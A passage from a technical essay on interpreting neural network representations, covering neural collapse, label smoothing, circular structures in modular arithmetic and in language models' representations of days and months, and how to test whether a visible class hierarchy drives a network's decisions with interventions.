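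Language models may stay closer to the early stage than either experiment suggests. Zhao and colleagues point out that their models saw the same inputs thousands of times, whereas language models usually see most of their text only once. They leave open whether the same stages occur when inputs are rarely repeated.

### Labels that remove similarity

Label smoothing penalizes the remaining similarities between classes more strongly. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by log 91, or about 4.5.

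Suppose a cat image starts with equal logits for all wrong classes, and its dog logit then rises by 1 while its truck logit falls by 1. At the ideal lead of 4.5, this raises the smoothed loss by about 0.011. With ordinary one-hot labels and a lead of 8, the same change raises the loss by only about 0.0004, so training does little to remove the difference.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that label smoothing pulled the images of each class into tighter clusters, and that the logits lost information about how images of one class resemble other classes. When a network was trained with smoothing, a second network trained to imitate its outputs learned less from it. The first network's accuracy did not suffer, so a flatter tree of classes need not come from a worse classifier.

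### A task with its own geometry

In some tasks, the labels are related in a way that training does not erase. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes a network trained on addition modulo 97, in which the count returns to 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The network receives two numbers and chooses one of 97 classes. Equal spacing would require 96 dimensions, but the network's output weights lay almost entirely in two, where they formed a circle. The vectors it learned for the input numbers formed a matching circle.

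A circle suits the task because each number can be represented as a turn by a certain angle, and adding two numbers then means combining two turns. The numbers can advance around the circle in any fixed step, not only in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Tan and colleagues reordered the labels before plotting them. No tree fits such a circle, just as none fits the days of the week, so a clustering program has to cut it at arbitrary points.

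Tan and colleagues describe how the circle might form. The output weights first settle into a plane. The error signal reaching the earlier layers then has no component outside that plane, so weight decay gradually removes everything else. They prove that, within a plane, equal angles give the lowest loss.

They also argue that weight decay favors the circle over equal spacing. In their example with 97 classes, the circle raises the cross-entropy by only about 0.24 but lowers a penalty on the weights from 96.5 to 13.9. The circle would therefore have the lower total loss whenever the penalty's coefficient exceeds about 0.003.

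However, the example fixes all vectors at length 1 and uses a scale at which the network barely distinguishes the classes. The correct class gets a probability of about 2.2% on the circle and 2.8% with equal spacing. To give the correct class a high probability on the circle, the network needs much larger weights, because neighbouring classes are so close. With two weight tables, a lead of at least 1 for every class requires a sum, measured as earlier for chains of tables, of 96 with equal spacing and about 46,000 on the circle. The circle requires the smaller sum only with six or more tables.

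The saving in weights may therefore not explain the result for a shallow network. A better explanation may be that the network cannot set a separate activation vector for each pair of numbers. It has to compute each vector from parts that it reuses in many sums, and the circle makes this possible. The theory of equal spacing does not include this constraint.

### Unequal distances between unit correlations

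Another recent result that seems to contradict equal spacing measures a different quantity. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained perceptrons with six hidden layers on four image collections. For each class, they computed how strongly every pair of units in a layer correlated across that class's images. They then built a tree that connects all the units as strongly as possible and sorted its links into a list. The distance between two classes was the difference between their lists.

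These distances were very uneven at the end of training. Their standard deviation was between 79% and 115% of their average (it would be 0% if the distances were equal). Yet in the same networks the class means moved towards equal spacing, and the measure of their departure from it fell from between 0.70 and 1.27 to between 0.19 and 0.27. The distances between lists therefore don't show that the class means form groups. The tree in this method connects units, so it isn't evidence of a hierarchy of classes either.

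Much of the unevenness came from units that were inactive for every image of some classes but active for others. In the last hidden layer, the distance between two classes closely tracked the difference in their numbers of inactive units, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. After Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto removed the units most affected, the average distance between classes still rose late in training, though generally less. They call the evidence preliminary and make no causal claim.

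Their method does apply to the variation that remains inside a collapsed class. Correlations don't change when all deviations from the class mean shrink by the same factor, so they can reveal patterns that are tiny compared with the distances between classes. To test how repeatable the patterns were, the researchers randomly split each class in half and compared the halves' lists. The difference between halves grew from 1–11% of the difference between classes to 26–72%. Much of the remaining variation in these networks may therefore be unstable, unlike the well-separated classes inside the merged CIFAR-10 labels.

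### Adding a tree to the loss

If ordinary training removes a hierarchy, researchers can ask for one explicitly. Sinha and colleagues add two terms to the usual loss:

loss = classification loss − α·(correlation with a given tree) + β·(distance of the root from the centre)

The first added term is a cophenetic correlation between distances in the representation and distances along a tree that the researchers supply. It rewards the network for placing classes close together when they share a branch. For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew the tree by hand, with the ten classes under "animal" and "transportation" and a root above both. The second added term keeps the root near the centre of the space. The constants α and β set the strength of the two terms.

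Sinha and colleagues argue that straight-line distances cannot reproduce a tree, so they measure the distances in hyperbolic space. Their argument is correct when the groups, as well as the classes, must have positions. For example, if three classes are each 1 from the centre of their group and 2 from one another, the centre must lie halfway between every two of them, which is impossible with straight-line distances.

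But they make the same claim for the classes alone, where it is false. Their example has one group of two classes and one of three. Classes in the same group are 2 apart, and each class is 4 from every class in the other group. Four dimensions are enough to reproduce these distances exactly. The three classes form a triangle in one plane, and the other two lie in a plane at right angles to it, each 3.83 from the triangle's centre. A layer of 512 units therefore has ample room for nested classes, so geometry does not explain why a trained network lacks them.

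When Sinha and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with straight-line distances, the correlation between those distances and the tree stayed below 1, and the fit was worse when the added loss term covered only the ten classes. The classification loss may be part of the reason, since it pushes the classes toward equal spacing, which works against the tree.

With hyperbolic distances, they report a closer fit to the tree and better classification, especially when the representation has few dimensions. They also report that the network became better at detecting images from outside its training classes without losing accuracy on familiar ones. These results show that a network can learn a hierarchy and still classify well, but not that the supplied tree is the natural one, because the same term would reward a network for placing airplanes next to dogs if the tree grouped them together. As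 with AlexNet's groups, a fair test of the gain in accuracy would need to compare it with the gain from arbitrary trees.

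## Experiments that test whether visible structure drives the decision

A trained network can contain a hierarchy without using it to classify. For the last hidden layer, we can partly check whether the network uses it from the formula for the logits, without an experiment. With 512 units and ten classes, at most nine directions of the activation vector h affect which class the network predicts. A change along the remaining 503 shifts all ten logits by the same amount, so the class probabilities don't change either.

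Even the gap between two groups of classes can lie in these ignored directions. Suppose all ten class means are 10 apart within the nine directions that affect the probabilities, and the animal means are also 10 away from the vehicle means along one direction that doesn't. Two animal means are then 10 apart, but an animal mean and a vehicle mean are √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, apart. A dendrogram would show a clean split between animals and vehicles, with a separation ratio of 0.71, although deleting that direction would change no probability. To rule this out, a researcher can project the class means onto the nine directions that affect the probabilities and rebuild the tree. Full neural collapse would also rule it out, because each class mean would point in the same direction as its row of W.

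The argument doesn't carry over to earlier layers, because the steps after them are not linear. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, a + b − 1) from two earlier activations, a and b, that are each 0 or 1. Raising a from 0 to 1 has no effect if b is 0, but switches the unit on if b is 1. For any one image, a layer of 512 units still has at least 503 directions in which a very small change has practically no effect. But these directions differ from image to image, so a direction that doesn't matter for one cat may matter for another. To find out what an earlier layer contributes, researchers have to change its activations and run the rest of the network.

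### A strong feature and a weak one

Even among the directions that affect a network's decision, the size of a difference is a poor guide to its importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a perceptron to answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions about strings of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was what value one input had, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new strings, computing each answer from its last hidden layer in a single linear step.

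*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) then measured how much of that layer's variance each feature explained, predicting each activation vector from the average vector for "yes" or "no". The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

These shares largely determine what a plot can show. If the total variance is 100 and the remaining 45 is unrelated to either feature, two strings with the same answers to both questions are typically 9.5 apart. The distance is typically 10.5 if only the hard answer differs and 17 if only the easy answer differs.

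In a plot of the first two principal components, the strings formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible. The hard feature appeared in the third component, or in a later one when the network had to compute more easy features. t-SNE did somewhat better with a single easy feature, but with enough of them it showed very clear clusters for the easy features and made the hard one difficult to find.

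An intervention confirmed that the network used both features. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the average "no" vector from the average "yes" vector and added multiples of the difference to the activations. Moving along the easy direction could reverse every easy answer without changing any hard answer. Likewise, moving along the hard direction could reverse every hard answer and leave the easy ones unchanged, unless the step was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller step because their "yes" and "no" groups lay closer together.

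When the researchers reduced the layer to its first two principal components, the network still answered every easy question correctly, but its accuracy on hard questions stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

Comparisons between networks can also mislead. *Representational similarity analysis* computes a similarity matrix for each network and correlates the matrices. By this measure, two networks that both answered odd-or-even questions could each look more similar to a network that answered only easy questions than to each other. Similar trees or similarity matrices in two networks are therefore weak evidence that the networks compute the same thing.

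### Why the shares are unequal

Learning order explains part of the imbalance. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and features learned early tend to keep a larger share of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the imbalance shrank but didn't disappear.

The number of ways to compute a feature also matters. For example, a network can check whether exactly one of X and Y is true by testing for "X or Y, but not both" or for "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods leave different patterns in the hidden units, so the researchers also counted the variance explained by every combination of the inputs that the hard question depends on. A large gap remained when the network had learned both questions together, but the gap disappeared when it had learned the hard one first.

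Features present in 10% of the strings also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them.

The feature that dominates an image network's representations can depend on the network's architecture. The researchers trained networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape. In ordinary convolutional networks, the most variance came from colour, which was the easiest of the three to learn. In ResNets, it came from shape, although they learned shape most slowly. So if the animal–vehicle contrast dominates a tree of CIFAR-10 classes, that may be because the network learned it first or because it suits the network's design, and other contrasts may matter just as much to the decision.

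In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues describe a limiting case, *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version hides 3 and 4 by adding the secret numbers 6 and 8 to them, respectively, and keeping only the last digit of each result, which gives 9 and 2. The computer adds these to get 11 and again keeps only the last digit, 1. Anyone who knows that the secret numbers add up to 14 can subtract its last digit, 4, from 1 and add 10 because the result is negative, which gives the correct answer, 7. Someone who sees only 9, 2 and 1 learns nothing about the original numbers.

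A system can therefore compute reliably while its intermediate values look meaningless, which disproves the general claim that whatever a system uses must be visible in its activations. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that trained networks encrypt their activations. They note that calculations on encrypted values are too slow for many practical uses, which may help explain why learned representations are usually simpler.

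### Simplified models that fail on new data

A plot or a set of clusters simplifies a network's activations, and researchers can test the simplified version by running the network with it in place of the original activations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this with small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. In attention, each token has a *query* vector and a *key* vector, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. The researchers simplified these vectors, or the pattern of matches, and compared the resulting predictions with the original model's.

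One task was to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The original models made no errors on familiar arrangements and almost none on new ones, but on strings with deeper nesting than in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

| Simplification | Familiar arrangements | New arrangements | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the directions of greatest variation | Nearly 100% the same predictions with four dimensions | Clearly less agreement | Less agreement |
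| Replace each vector with its nearest k-means centre | Good agreement | Less agreement | Less agreement |
| Give all attention to the best match | Good agreement | Good agreement | Less agreement, but slightly higher accuracy than the original |

The reduced vectors captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which were often enough for familiar strings. A version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original model still succeeded. The last row shows that a simplified model can also be more accurate than the original, so researchers need to check whether the two agree as well as how accurate each one is.

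Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They tested the models on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. When they reduced the dimensions of the queries and keys in one attention component at a time, the simplified models consistently agreed with the originals more on Java than on the other languages. Agreement fell most on names that had already occurred in the same function. Reducing one component from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the new languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, perhaps because other clues in real code help to predict the brackets.

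The models were small, and the researchers computed the directions and cluster centres from training data only, so more varied data might have narrowed the gap. Still, agreement on familiar inputs does not show that a few clusters or dimensions contain everything the network uses.

### Circles of days and months

Clustering can also reveal structure that affects the network's output. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped sparse-autoencoder features with similar directions, rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the results with PCA. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order in one group, and the months did the same in another.

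They then gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly. Llama 3 8B, which also had the circles, answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 had the circles too but got 8 and 10 right, about as many as random guessing would, so having the circles was not enough to solve the task.

To intervene, the researchers fitted a plane to the circle in the activations of the word "Monday". They moved the activation's position in this plane to that of another day, such as Friday, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. If later layers use this position to determine the starting day, the model should now answer Sunday. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation vector did.

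The plane found by clustering also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, using it left the logit of the original answer 2.01 below that of the new answer on average, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted directly to the questions. When Engels and colleagues used the same two planes in layer 6, the gap was 2.32 for the plane from clustering and about zero for the other. The clustered features evidently captured something that was not specific to one layer.

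The intervention showed that a position in the plane is enough to determine which day the model starts from. It did not show that the model normally relies on this plane alone, because averaging removed any other information about the day. It also did not show that the circular order matters. Later layers could look up the day equally well from seven distinct points in any order, so a model might have a circle of days without calculating by moving around it.

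Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model combines the two numbers in layer 18, where information about the answer first appears at the last token. But the researchers could not reliably find the answers arranged in a circle at that token until layers 22 to 25.

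To test this explanation, Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activations that held the result of a month question and put it into an ordinary addition problem. The model gave the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The addition uses other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years. They traced the addition mainly to 28 units in layer 18. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The study covered only one model, so Mistral may use its circle differently.

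### The space between the days

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, because phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activations towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). They found that clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

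They then used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activations up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along a direction that separated early from late times of day moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. A random direction had almost no effect. The plane thus contained a little information about the time of day, but the model used a different direction to predict the hour.

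Gupta and colleagues found little reason in real text to interpret the gaps between days as intermediate values. They took 16-token excerpts ending in the name of a day and compared versions that differed only in that name. After they subtracted the average effect of each context, the activations formed seven clusters with mostly empty space between them. When they moved activations around the circle in an early layer, the model's predictions changed little near each day and rapidly between days. In a late layer the predictions changed more smoothly, so the choice of layer alone could have made the circle seem continuous.

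### A test for cat and dog

The same methods apply to the CIFAR-10 tree in which cat joins dog and all the animals form one branch. They can test whether the network uses a contrast between animals and vehicles when it classifies a cat.

The researcher should write down a prediction before looking at any results. Let g be the average of the class means of the five animals other than cats, minus the average of the four vehicle means. If cats share an animal contrast that the network uses, moving them a moderate step in the direction −g should make the network classify them as vehicles, not as birds or horses. Cats are left out of g because including them would make the step also remove what is specific to cats, and any arbitrary group containing cats would then look more convincing.

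The next step is to check the distances in all 512 dimensions. If the animals are not closer to each other than to the vehicles there, the branch comes from the plot or the clustering program, and there is no group to test. If the group is real but an untrained network has it too, training did not create it, though the trained network may still use it. In an untrained version of Lampinen and colleagues' network, a linear probe could read out the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy, and the trained network used that feature.

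The researcher can create a shuffled baseline by repeating the whole test with other groups. There are 126 ways to choose five companions for cat from the other nine classes, and one of them gives the real animal group. If the network uses the contrast, that group should rank at or near the top of the 126.

An invented example shows what to expect in the last hidden layer. Each class mean has its own component of length 1, at right angles to those of all other classes, so any two classes are 1.41 apart. In the nested cases, an extra direction separates animals from vehicles by 2. The network picks the class with the nearest mean, with distance measured only in the directions that affect its logits. Cat's lead over truck is the squared distance from a typical cat image to the truck mean minus its squared distance to the cat mean, measured in those same directions.

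| | Nested, gap used | Nested, gap ignored | Equally spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two animals | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Distance between an animal and a vehicle | 2.45 | 2.45 | 1.41 |
| Step that turns a cat into a vehicle, as a multiple of g | 0.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Cat's lead over truck before removing g | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat's lead over truck after removing g | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The two nested networks would produce the same dendrogram, and only the interventions can distinguish them. If the network uses the gap between the groups, it will classify a cat as a vehicle before the intervention has moved the cat the full distance between them. If the network does not use the gap, the step must be the same multiple of g as when the classes are equally spaced.

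Even in a real network, the last hidden layer needs no experiment, because adding −t·g to its activations changes every image's logits by −t·Wg. For earlier layers, the researcher has to change the activations and run the remaining layers. If the network then classifies cat images as other animals, or as a random mixture of classes, g matters in some way but doesn't work as the claimed contrast.

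To remove the direction, the researcher gives all images the same position along g, halfway between the two groups, and leaves everything else unchanged. In the nested network that uses the gap, this reduces the cat's lead over truck by almost two thirds, but the network still classifies the cat correctly because the cat's own component is enough. A researcher who recorded only accuracy might conclude that the network doesn't use the contrast, so it is better to record the logits too. In earlier layers, other components may also compensate for the loss. If removing the direction makes the network confuse animals with vehicles but still distinguish cats from dogs, this supports the claim. If it harms all distinctions equally, the direction probably has a more general role.

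Success in all these tests would not show that the network first separates animals from vehicles and only then identifies the animal. If it worked in that order, its later comparison of cat with dog would depend on the earlier result. Shifting the activations for cat and dog images to the vehicle side in an early layer should then weaken the difference between cats and dogs in later layers. If that difference stays the same, the network probably computes the two distinctions in parallel.

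The final step is to repeat the test with new images and with networks trained from different starting weights. The results of Friedman and colleagues suggest that the new images should differ in kind, for example in background or colour, rather than just being more photographs from the same collection. If the effect disappears when vehicles appear on grass, the direction may represent the background.

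### Steps outside the normal range

A large enough step along g makes the network classify a cat as a vehicle even if the classes are equally spaced. In the example, this takes a step of length 2.7, almost twice the distance between any two classes, and ends at a point far from every real image. A researcher who keeps increasing the step until the class changes will therefore find an effect in all three networks.

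Large steps can also activate parts of a network that are normally inactive. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, x − 5), and x lies between 0 and 3 for all real images. The unit never affects a normal decision, but pushing x to 8 switches it on and may change the answer. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, steering the model to a chosen sum required enlarging the circles to ten times their normal size. That result alone leaves some doubt about how the model uses the circles at their normal size. Their experiments that transferred or removed activations don't have this weakness.

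Small moves can mislead in the opposite way. If a network's response changes in jumps, as Gupta and colleagues found with days, moving a cat a third of the way towards the vehicles may have no visible effect even though the network uses that direction. It is better to test a range of distances, up to the normal distance between the groups, and to compare each move with moves of the same length in random directions.

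A safer alternative is to set the cat image's position along g to that of an actual truck image. That value is within the normal range, but its combination with the cat's other activations may be unusual. To check, the researcher can compare the altered vector's distance from its nearest real neighbour with the usual distance between neighbours.

Even a well-controlled intervention tests only the direction researchers choose. They usually choose it with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test a weak feature that these methods miss. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause of the decision.
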